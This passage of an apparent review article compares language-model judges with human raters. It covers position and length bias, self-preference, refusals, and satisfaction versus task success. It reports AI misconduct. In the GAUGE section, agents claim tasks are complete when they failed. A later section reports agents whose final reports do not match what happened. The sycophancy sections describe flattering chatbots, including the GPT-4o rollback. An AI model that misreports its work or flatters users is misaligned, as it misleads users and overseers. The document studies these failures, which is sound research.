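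They then set aside one person at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the models matched the person set aside on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed with each other much more on texts that people disagreed on.

Clearer rules reduced the disagreement in one study. After the researchers wrote fuller definitions and instructions for mixed cases, chance-corrected agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with those people, but two small older models did worse with the longer rules.

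Given these results, it is unreasonable to count every mismatch with a human label as the model's error. The results apply only partly to chatbot ratings, because coders try to apply someone else's definition, and a better definition helps them do it. Users who vote for the answer they like have no definition to apply, and giving them one would replace their preference with the researcher's. The human coders also had no training, so a trained team would probably have agreed more and set a higher standard for the models.

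### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) report a gap that differences between people cannot explain. In part of their study, three people and five language models scored each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. They scored linguistic acceptability, hallucinations (invented content), and task quality, meaning whether the answer met requirements that a rater could check. The researchers treat linguistic acceptability and hallucinations as subjective.

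The table gives the average correlations between pairs of raters. Its last column tests whether judges and people are measuring the same quality, each with their own random errors. If they were, the correlation between a judge and a person should be about the geometric mean of the correlation between two judges and the correlation between two people.

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Expected if only random errors differ |
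|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

On the two subjective qualities, model judges agree with one another about as much as people do, but a judge and a person agree much less. Carelessness, inconsistency and varied tastes among people would also lower the correlation between two people, so the expected agreement between a judge and a person already accounts for them. The remaining gap means that the judges' ratings of these qualities follow a shared pattern that differs from the one in people's ratings. The gap is much smaller for task quality.

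Two judges in *Distill, Debate, Discover* also agreed far more often than its two researchers did, giving the same verdict 82% of the time. One researcher gave many ties, which accounts for part of that difference. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, language models generally agreed with each other more than the students did.

Nakamura and colleagues found no such gap with recent models, and the task is a likely reason. Their human and model raters had written rules for what to look for, and ratings of task quality similarly relied on checkable requirements. Judging whether language is acceptable depends more on the individual rater. The task may not explain the whole difference, though, because the studies also used different languages and models, and Mukherjee and colleagues' five judges included the older GPT-4.

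Using more model judges did not solve the problem in the Indian data either. Averaging their scores removed the quirks of individual models and brought the result closer to the models' consensus, but no closer to the human consensus.

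## What judges reward and what users reward

To find out which preferences, if any, automated judges share but people lack, researchers describe every pair of answers by the same list of features, then estimate how much each feature affects users' choices and the judge's. Reading disagreements one at a time rarely identifies these preferences, because the longer answer a judge picks is often also more detailed and better formatted.

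### Comparing weights

Suppose two features describe each pair of programming answers: which has the longer explanation, and which fits the user's own problem more closely. Each feature has a value *d* of 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Logistic regression then relates the features to the choice:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2)}}$$

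The weights *w* show how strongly each feature pulls the choice, and *b* is any lean towards A that the features do not explain. A computer finds the weights that best fit the users' votes, then repeats the exercise with the judge's verdicts on the same pairs. The results might be:

| | Longer explanation | Closer fit to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Users' weight | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Judge's weight | 0.4 | 0.2 |
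| Judge minus users | +0.6 | −0.6 |

If A explains more, B fits the problem better, and *b* is zero, the formula gives A a 27% chance of being preferred by users and a 55% chance of being preferred by the judge.

A judge's weights can differ from users' weights even when their preferences are the same. Random verdicts shrink every weight. If a judge had exactly the users' preferences but flipped a coin on half the pairs, a weight of 1.0 would come out at about 0.5, and the judge would seem to undervalue whatever users like. Weights are also less reliable for features that usually occur together, because the data provide little evidence of how much each one matters.

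### Thirteen judges of code

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in a tool called TRACE. The study took about 500 user choices from each of three settings: code completion, code editing and chat. In code completion, programmers accept one of two suggestions inside their editor. In code editing, they mark a passage, describe the change they want and choose between two results. In chat, users vote on answers to programming questions in Arena. The 13 judges were seven general models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), four models trained specially for judging, and two reward models.

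GPT-4o described differences between sample answers, and three engineers explained their own choices on 30 pairs per setting. A language model merged these descriptions and explanations into ten features for each setting. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair had more of each feature, judging every pair with the answers in both orders. If its mark for a feature depended on the order, the researchers recorded no difference.

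As a group, the judges weighted eight features significantly differently from users. In code completion, judges gave more weight to whether the logic matched the expected behaviour and less to whether the code was explicit and easy to follow. For example, one user chose a completion that wrote out the starting case of a calculation, while five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict chose a more compact version. Judges also gave explicit code less weight than users did in edits.

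In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while users preferred shorter ones and cared more about solutions suited to their particular problem. GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Skywork Critic each weighted explanation 0.28 to 0.36 higher than users did. A better explanation therefore raised an answer's odds with these judges by about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as with users.

Individual judges differed from users in different directions. In edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B gave explicit code less weight than users did, while Skywork Critic gave it more. Mittal and colleagues report 35 significant differences between a single judge and users across 390 combinations of judge and feature, but about 20 would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level. Their test for single judges also treats the users' weights as exact, although these are estimated from only about 500 votes per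 setting. If a user weight came out too low by chance, many judges would seem to overvalue that feature at once.

### Two accuracy figures and position bias

Mittal and colleagues showed each pair to the language-model judges in both orders and report two kinds of accuracy. *Positional accuracy* excludes pairs on which the judge's verdict changed with the order. *Overall accuracy* includes them and, judging by the reported numbers, counts them as wrong. Dividing overall accuracy by positional accuracy therefore gives the share of pairs that received the same verdict in both orders. The table shows the judge with the highest positional accuracy in each setting.

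| Setting | Judge | Positional accuracy | Overall accuracy | Pairs with a steady verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 82% |
| Code edits | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 32.0% | 57% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 24.4% | 36% |

The main result, that the best judges are 6 to 18 points above chance, is based on positional accuracy, for which chance is 50%. On overall accuracy, a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero.

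Atla Selene 1 leads the chat column mainly because positional accuracy excludes the 64% of pairs on which it gave no steady verdict (some of these may be unreadable replies). GPT-5 mini would be far more useful to a developer, because it was steady on 88% of pairs and nearly as accurate on them, at 65.6%. The low overall scores of many judges therefore reflect position bias as well as different preferences, but position bias does not explain the poor results on edits. Even with changed verdicts removed, the best of 13 judges was right on 56% of fewer than 300 pairs, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

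The order of the answers also affects which one users choose. Programmers may accept the first completion without looking at the second, so Mittal and colleagues kept only cases where the user chose the second. Users in those cases are more likely to have compared the two, but this filter also removes cases where users compared both and preferred the first.

The researchers also found that a majority of human annotators matched the user's choice 83.3% of the time for completions, 66.7% for edits and 70.0% for chat. Each figure is based on 30 examples, so the margins of error are 13 to 17 points. For chat, 70.0% is not meaningfully better than the best judge's 67.4%. The completion result is stronger evidence that people can predict these choices better than the judges did, although a majority has an advantage over a single judge.

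### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared how users and two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, rated refusals in 49,938 single-question Arena battles. It distinguished ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical refusals, which cite a limit of the system, such as having no live data. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers sorted the replies with about 88% accuracy.

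| Rater | Ethical refusals: win / loss / draw | Technical refusals: win / loss / draw |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% / 51% / 41% | 16% / 46% / 39% |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 59% / 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 58% / 15% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

The win rates alone exaggerate the difference between users and judges, because the judges declared fewer draws and therefore more wins of every kind. Excluding draws, ethical refusals won 14% of the time with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. The shares for technical refusals were much closer, at 26%, 31% and 27%, so the judges rated refusals more favorably than users did mainly when the refusals were on ethical grounds.

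Pasch also estimated how a refusal affects an answer's chance of winning, controlling for each answer's length and similarity to the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered that chance by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama. The drop was larger for ethical refusals with users, and for technical refusals with both model judges.

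Part of the gap may come from battles in which both chatbots refused. A user would probably call these a draw, while a judge that seldom calls draws would name one refusal the winner. Pasch's adjustment for the opposing answer only partly corrects for this. But double refusals are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because they should have the same effect on technical refusals, where the gap is small.

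Pasch suggests that developers train models to value caution, and that the models apply the same values when they judge. He did not test this, and he takes no position on whether users or judges are right. A user who wants help with something dangerous has a reason to vote against a refusal. The two judges are now old models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### A user's preference plus deviations

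TRACE fits users and judges separately. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, connect them in one formula, which they call Bridge. It treats a judge's score as a hidden human preference *Z*<sup>h</sup> plus deviations tied to features *x*:

$$Z^{l} = \beta Z^{h} + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots$$

β sets how strongly the judge's score follows the human preference. A γ of zero means that the judge values that feature as people do. A positive γ means that the judge values it more, and a negative γ that it values it less.

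Nobody can observe *Z*<sup>h</sup>, so the researchers start from the judge's verdicts. They find how likely the judge is to return A, B or draw, either from the probabilities the model assigns to each verdict or by asking it 50 times. They convert these probabilities into the score *Z*<sup>l</sup>, then use that score and the features together to predict the users' votes. If users choose long answers more often than the judge's score alone would predict, the γ for length is negative.

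They applied this to 5,000 single-question Arena battles, with six judges ranging from GPT-4.1 to small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. They began with 47 features and merged those that closely overlapped. Three showed significant deviations, and all six judges deviated in the same direction:

- Length: users valued it more than the judges did.
- Creativity and engagement: users valued these more too.
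- Bold text: the judges valued it more.

GPT-4.1's deviations were −0.54, −0.32 and +0.25 for each one-standard-deviation increase in the feature. The other five judges' length deviations ranged from −1.02 to −2.05. On BigGen Bench, where people scored single answers against written criteria, the length deviation was again negative for every judge. On technical Arena questions, the researchers found no significant deviations, but this sample was smaller and could have missed real ones.

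Random error could also explain the length result. Suppose a judge values length and everything else exactly as users do, but its scores contain noise. Length is measured without noise, so using it alongside the scores would predict users' votes better than using the scores alone. Bridge would report this improvement as a negative γ, even though the judge has no bias. If the noise varied as much as all the other qualities combined, the γ for a feature that users weight at 1 would be about −1.

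The results partly fit this explanation. Judges with larger length deviations also tended to have larger deviations on the other two features, as they would if their scores were noisier. The bold-text result fits less well, since noise could produce it only if users disliked bold text once the other features were accounted for. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the formula being roughly right and that they describe associations, not causes.

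### Length bias

People who complain that automated judges favor long answers may mean that these judges reward length that adds nothing, or that they reward length more than users do. The first can be true without the second, because users may reward length just as much.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether automated judges prefer longer answers by padding answers without improving them. Positive scores meant that a judge favoured the longer answer. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. The paper also tested answers with real content removed, and all five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases.

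Studies of ordinary answers are less able to separate the effects of length and content. In medical tests, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in a judge's ranking on one set of questions and 3.0 places in six-turn conversations. The study compared answers to the same question and controlled for which model wrote them, but a longer medical answer may also contain more of what a patient needs.

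It is less clear whether judges favour length more than people do, because people favour it too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that human choices in training data favour longer answers and flattery. Pasch's analysis compared users and two judges on the same Arena battles. One standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 11 points with users, 6 with GPT-4o and 14 with Llama 3 70B.

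This helps to reconcile Bridge with earlier results. The AlpacaEval judge plainly favoured long answers, but Maia Polo and colleagues found that its base model, GPT-4 Turbo, gave length less weight than users did in Arena votes. In TRACE, judges preferred longer explanations than users wanted, which seems to contradict Bridge, but the two studies measure different things. TRACE covers programming questions, where a user may want only the code, and measures how clear and detailed the explanation is. Bridge measures the length of the whole answer across all kinds of question.

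A judge can choose the longer answer in most of its mistakes without being biased toward length. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with people 419 times, and in 248 of those cases (59%) it chose a long answer over the concise one that people preferred. Random mistakes would give the same figure if people had preferred the concise answer in 59% of all pairs.

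Length bias also has to be measured separately for each judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of four judges, all but Skywork, and warns that a judge's accuracy in matching human choices can hide such differences.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers or those from its own family of models. Users who vote with the names hidden have no such reason to favour a developer's models, so this bias could move those models up a judge's ranking without making users any happier. But a strong model may also give its own answers high scores because they are good, so several studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adjust for quality.

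Comparing a judge's raw scores for its own text and for other models' text is a misleading way to measure self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges scored both. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own text 1.09 points higher, GPT-5.5 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 0.90 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Labels that identify an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can still bias the scores, which is a reason to leave names out of the judge's prompt.

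A judge's votes for its own wrong answers are also flawed evidence of self-preference, because a model that gets a hard problem wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to that problem as well. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers from another model of similar ability. If a judge chose its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the five-point difference would count as self-preference.

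A judge can also favour another company's models. In Han and Kim's test, GPT-6 Luna, made by OpenAI, overrated Anthropic's models. Researchers could detect this bias by comparing the judge's scores for every model family with users' votes on the same battles, but not by checking only whether the judge favours its own answers.

### Agreeing on the qualities but not the winner

Comparing weights assumes that users and judges see the same qualities in an answer and differ only in how much they value them. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by having 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 datasets. The judges chose a winner and separately judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as warmth, detail and factual accuracy.

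Seven people did the same for 23 selected pairs, with two or three attributes each. In one pair, a user wants to tell a partner company that their team would like to write the first draft of a contract. Answer A is a long, courteous email and answer B is a short one. All seven people found A warmer and B more direct, as did every judge with a consistent view (18 on warmth and 17 on directness). But the people preferred B by four to three, while the judges preferred A by 15 to 6.

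With only seven people, that difference could be chance, and the dataset had cut A short. The contrast was clearer when a user greeted the chatbot as the Star Wars character Obi-Wan Kenobi. One answer played along, and the other explained that it was an AI. People and judges mostly agreed that the first was more creative and the second more open about its limits. All six people who chose a winner preferred the first, but 12 of the 21 judges preferred the second.

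Across the 23 pairs, two people agreed on 92% of attribute comparisons and 62% of winners. Cao and colleagues chose 21 of the pairs because models disagreed on them, and the two people picked a winner before considering the attributes, so these rates do not apply to ordinary answers.

The larger study of judges shows the same pattern. When two judges picked opposite winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons that counted. The weights from fitting the logistic formula to each judge's choices were stable within a judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Following instructions had more weight than correctness for Gemma-4-31B, and empathy had more weight than correctness for Gemma-3-27B. Adjusting only the weights to suit each dataset's labels, with the attribute comparisons kept fixed, raised average agreement with the labels on new pairs from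 66.5% to 72.0%.

The 86% figure includes an attribute only if both judges gave the same reading in both orders, which happened in 22% of comparisons between judges with opposite winners. Overall choices weren't filtered this way, because the judges chose winners in only one order. When a single reading was used for both, the advantage disappeared, with agreement at 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on winners. If "no clear difference" counts as a reading, judges agreed less on attributes than on winners. Judges with opposite winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time. Different priorities are therefore only one cause of disagreement, since judges also often disagree about which answer is more accurate.

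### When a model scores the features

The main objection to these comparisons is that a language model usually scores the features. In TRACE, GPT-5.1 labeled which explanation was clearer. If GPT-5.1 and the judge models assess clarity similarly but people assess it differently, the judges' choices will match GPT-5.1's scores more closely than users' choices do. Clarity will then seem to influence the judges more, even if it matters just as much to users but they consider different answers clear.

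*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) offers evidence that models and people can interpret the same feature differently. Model judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. People evidently meant something more than word count by wordiness, perhaps how much of the text was unnecessary. A study that used the models' ratings could easily report a difference in taste when the two groups had different ideas of wordiness.

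Mittal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.905 between GPT-5.1's original and repeated scores. This rules out much random error, but GPT-5.1 could still score clarity in a consistently unusual way.

The objection affects some results more than others. If judges and the model that scores features interpret a feature in the same way, judges should mostly seem to overvalue it. That would account more for their seeming to reward explanations than for the low weight they give explicit code. Noise in the verdicts makes judges seem to undervalue features, so it could explain some of the low weight on code. In Bridge, the objection applies to creativity, which a model scores, but not to length and bold text, which a program can count. It applies less to Pasch's classifier, which learned from refusals that people labelled by hand. The padding experiment needs no feature scores, since the researchers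 know which answer they made longer. For features such as clarity or warmth, researchers can test the objection directly by having people score a sample of the same pairs and checking whether the gap between users and judges remains when those scores replace the model's.

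## When users approve of answers that fail

A high rating shows that someone liked an answer. Developers often take it to mean that the answer was also correct or helped the person, but users can like answers that are wrong or don't help them. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister may like hearing that they were right, even though a push to apologise would help them more, and nobody can look up the correct answer. A user may also like a friendly confirmation that their flight has been cancelled, but they need the chatbot to actually cancel it. The cancellation is a verifiable outcome because the airline's records show whether it happened.

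### A satisfied customer and an unchanged order

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) includes a test conversation in which a customer asked an online shop's chatbot to change all their pending t-shirt orders to purple, size small, v-neck and polyester. The chatbot checked the customer's identity, listed the options and reported that both changes were complete. The customer ended the conversation satisfied. Three people who read it later rated it 5.5 out of 7, and an automated judge gave it 7. But one pending order had not changed, so the task had failed.

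A language model played the customer, but a real customer could have made the same mistake, since the chatbot's replies made it seem that everything had gone well. The judge could also see the *tool calls*, the commands the chatbot used to look up and change records, and 12 of the 13 were correct.

### Satisfaction and success in GAUGE

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, who work at Amazon, tested a common way of choosing between versions of a customer-service chatbot. Simulated customers talk to each version, a judge scores the conversations, and the developer releases the version with the higher score. GAUGE compares the judge's scores with whether each task succeeded. The tasks come from τ²-bench, a public test in which agents (chatbots that can take actions) serve the customers of a shop or an airline. The main set has 25 agents, built from models by six providers, and about 3,700 conversations.

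The judges worked from two prompts. With the *satisfaction prompt*, a judge played an ordinary shopper and saw only the messages a customer would see. With the *supervisor prompt*, the judge also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and mainly scored whether the agent had followed company rules and resolved the task. A panel of three people who did not know the outcomes rated a separate sample of 150 conversations on a scale of 1 to 7.

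The judges did extremely well on the usual test, which is agreement with people. Claude Opus 4.8's scores correlated at 0.846 with the panel's satisfaction ratings, and GPT-5.5's at 0.827, against a human ceiling that the researchers put at 0.85. But the panel's satisfaction was almost unrelated to success. The panel rated 40 conversations at 5 or higher, and 23 of them (57.5%) had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample.

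| Rater | Sample | Failed, among conversations rated satisfying | Failed, among all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 150 conversations | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Opus 4.8, satisfaction prompt | 150 conversations | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Opus 4.8, supervisor prompt | 150 conversations | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Opus 4.8, satisfaction prompt | Main set | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Opus 4.8, supervisor prompt | Main set | 20.0% | 40.2% |

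The judge did better when it was given the tool calls and the goal. In the main set, the conversations it approved failed half as often as the average conversation. On the panel's sample, the drop in the failure rate was much smaller, from 57.3% to 47.6%. Comparing the panel's 57.5% with the judge's 20.0% would exaggerate the judge's advantage because the two figures come from samples with different failure rates.

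Most failures also leave few visible signs. Of 1,485 failed conversations in the main set, 96.5% ended normally, and only 3.5% broke off partway.

### Why 57.5% is not a rate for real customers

The panel's instructions partly explain this result. Raters were told to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Raters who followed these instructions would not have tried to work out whether the task had succeeded. But their separate ratings of how helpful the agent seemed did not indicate success any better.

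The panellists also read simulated users' conversations rather than their own, had nothing at stake, and could not find out later that the wrong shirt had arrived. Because the researchers stratified the sample, its failure rate does not reflect how often agents normally fail. The 57.5% comes from only 40 satisfying conversations, so its margin of error is about 15 points. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations, −0.147, is better evidence and makes a strong positive link in this sample very unlikely.

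The sample apparently came from conversations with 12 versions of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately impaired four of these, for example by cutting replies short. The panel gave three of the impaired versions lower average ratings than any working version, so people did notice some breakdowns. The fourth had to stop after six steps and completed no tasks, yet it averaged 4.64, higher than all but one of the working versions.

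These averages make the overall correlation harder to interpret. The crippled versions nearly always failed and mostly got low ratings, which should have linked satisfaction to success. The correlation was slightly negative instead, so the panel must have rated the working versions' failures higher than their successes. One possible reason is that an agent sometimes succeeds by refusing a request. If company rules forbid a refund, the correct response disappoints the customer. Such cases would show that customers and companies want different things, not that customers overlook mistakes.

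Elsewhere in GAUGE, satisfaction does give some information about success. When GPT-5.4 played the customers in a set of shop conversations, 69.8% of the conversations that the satisfaction prompt approved had failed, compared with about 79% of all conversations in the set. The researchers' conclusion that satisfaction gives essentially no information about success is therefore too strong as a general rule. Their data better support the narrower claim that a satisfied rating is far from enough to show that a task succeeded.

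### A good ranking that fails on close pairs

With the supervisor prompt, Opus 4.8 ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. As in other rankings, the correlation was high despite errors on close pairs. Opus preferred the worse agent in 0.9% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, but in 31% of closer pairs (27 of 87).

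That 31% error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 50%. Some of the apparent errors may also be correct rankings, because each agent's measured success rate is uncertain by several points, and the agent that looks worse in a close pair may be the better one. Averaging four judges still gave the wrong order in 27 of the 87 pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The error rate fell to 14.8% when the judge ranked only pairs whose score difference could be distinguished from chance, but this left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

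Even the satisfaction prompt ranked about 90% of the clearly unequal pairs correctly. Better models tend to complete more tasks and hold more pleasant conversations, so average satisfaction can identify a much better agent even when satisfaction is a poor guide to any single conversation.

### Learners who approved of wrong answers

GAUGE also includes a small replication with real users. It uses conversations from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), in which paid participants worked through a mathematics problem with an AI tutor, submitted a final answer and rated the tutor from 1 to 10. Of 31 conversations that users rated 8 or higher, 12 (38.7%) ended in a wrong answer.

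In one problem, 11 players each pass to every other player three times, and the user had to find the total number of passes. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but then congratulated the user on a total of 165, when the correct answer is 330. The user gave the tutor 10 out of 10, while Opus 4.8 with the supervisor prompt gave it 1 out of 7.

This result avoids the panel's main weakness because the raters held the conversations themselves. But 31 conversations leave a margin of error of about 17 points, and Bodhwani and colleagues give no failure rate for lower-rated conversations. If half of those lower-rated conversations had failed, a high rating would still be a useful sign. A wrong final answer is also not always the tutor's fault. Dou and colleagues found 34 cases in which two people had worked on the same problem with the same tutor, and in about a third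 of them, only one person got it right.

Learners are badly placed to catch a tutor's errors because they don't already know the answer. Users can do better when they can inspect the result. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate websites on behalf of simulated users. When the agents reported back, the simulated users judged 56% of 800 failed tasks to be complete. After checking the state of the site, they judged only 27% to be complete. The agents' final reports did not always match what had happened, so they could easily mislead a user who relied on them.

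### Flattery that people like

Approval is also a poor guide when an answer pleases the user through excessive agreement or flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how sycophancy affects people who seek advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers higher (by about 9%, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues).

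The experiment separates whether people liked an answer from whether it served them, though only over a short time. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they later reconciled. They also did not check who was at fault in these real conflicts, and someone who had done nothing wrong may have had no reason to apologise. The results were similar in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute.

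HUMAINE's votes suggest that sycophancy wins some comparisons but matters less than substance, meaning how well an answer achieved the user's goal. Prolific reports *odds ratios*, which here are the factors that multiply an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of some quality than its rival. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Across all votes, the ratio was 1.33 for sycophancy and 1.49 for substance. After adjusting for the strength of the models, the ratios were 1.12 and 1.28, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 53% and 56%, respectively.

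The sycophancy ratio across all votes is higher than the adjusted ratio, which suggests that the models people preferred were, on the whole, somewhat more flattering. Prolific attributes the gap to flattering models being weak, but weak models would lose more often, making the ratio across all votes lower than the adjusted one. The adjusted ratio is the better estimate of the effect of flattery itself.

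HUMAINE participants also slightly preferred answers that were more confident than their evidence justified. The answer whose certainty better matched its evidence had an odds ratio of 0.91, so it lost slightly more often than it won. This makes ratings a less reliable guide to correctness, because users who can't check a claim may take confidence as a sign that it is true.

Prolific claims that the crowd rewards substance over flattery "2.5 to 1". This ratio compares votes for a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering with votes for a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. The first kind was 2.49 times as common. But the shares of the two kinds differed by only six to ten percentage points, so together they make up at most about a quarter of all votes. A language model scored the answers for substance and flattery, and nobody checked whether the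 "effective" answers were true.

### Agreement that users were right to want

A chatbot should agree with a user who correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so a measure of sycophancy should not count all agreement as a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model first assess the user's claim, then score how much each answer agreed with it. The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test answers.

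They applied the method to three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, and Chatbot Arena. The first two came from recruited people. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer, and Community Alignment had participants from five countries.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
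| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People's preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. But Arena's largest reported gap, 23.4 points, was for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. In Community Alignment, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. The researchers suggest the difference comes partly from what each project asked people to do. An Arena visitor picks the answer they like, while someone recruited for a study of values may think harder about whether an answer is justified.

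Replacing users with an automated judge does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that could lead a judge to favour agreement. They then trained a small model using judges instructed either to emphasise or to suppress these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does, because the researchers selected values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

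### Ratings before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a suspicion without evidence or writing a message for the user to send to a partner. Users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of the flagged conversations than of rated conversations overall.

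The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's moral verdicts or sent messages it had written, and many of these users expressed regret. Ratings can therefore depend on whether users already know the consequences. But this result follows partly from the method, because the signs of harm that the model looked for often included regret. The comparison also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

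The study then tested a reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such behaviour. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest had no clear effect on how many were harmful. Users' ratings had suggested a preference for the harmful answers, but the reward model's scores showed no clear preference either way.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later described which checks had supported the release:

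| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated and other offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI had to choose between the experts' misgivings and the favourable tests, and released the update because users had responded positively. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

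OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account three days later, it added that the update combined several changes, including the new training signal from thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

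The thumbs ratings helped train the update and were also among the measures in the user trial. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if it has not become more useful. The trial was therefore weak independent evidence that the training had worked.

User feedback also helped expose the problem after release, so the episode is a reason to doubt quick approval from a small trial, but not all user feedback. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

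### What users know about their own needs

Users know why they asked a question, so their approval of an answer doesn't necessarily mean they are easily pleased. Prolific found that HUMAINE participants favoured answers that fitted their own situation, with an odds ratio of 1.21 after adjusting for the models' strength and 1.17 after also adjusting for substance.

An assistant can also complete a task without meeting the user's needs. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) scored assistants separately on completing a task and on meeting the simulated user's needs. When the user was full of self-doubt and wanted a fact checked against their records, the assistants got their highest average score for the task, 78.7, and their lowest for the user's needs, 37.1. In another case, the assistant wrote a correct program, which would have passed a check of the program alone, but wrongly explained the step that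 the user wanted to understand.

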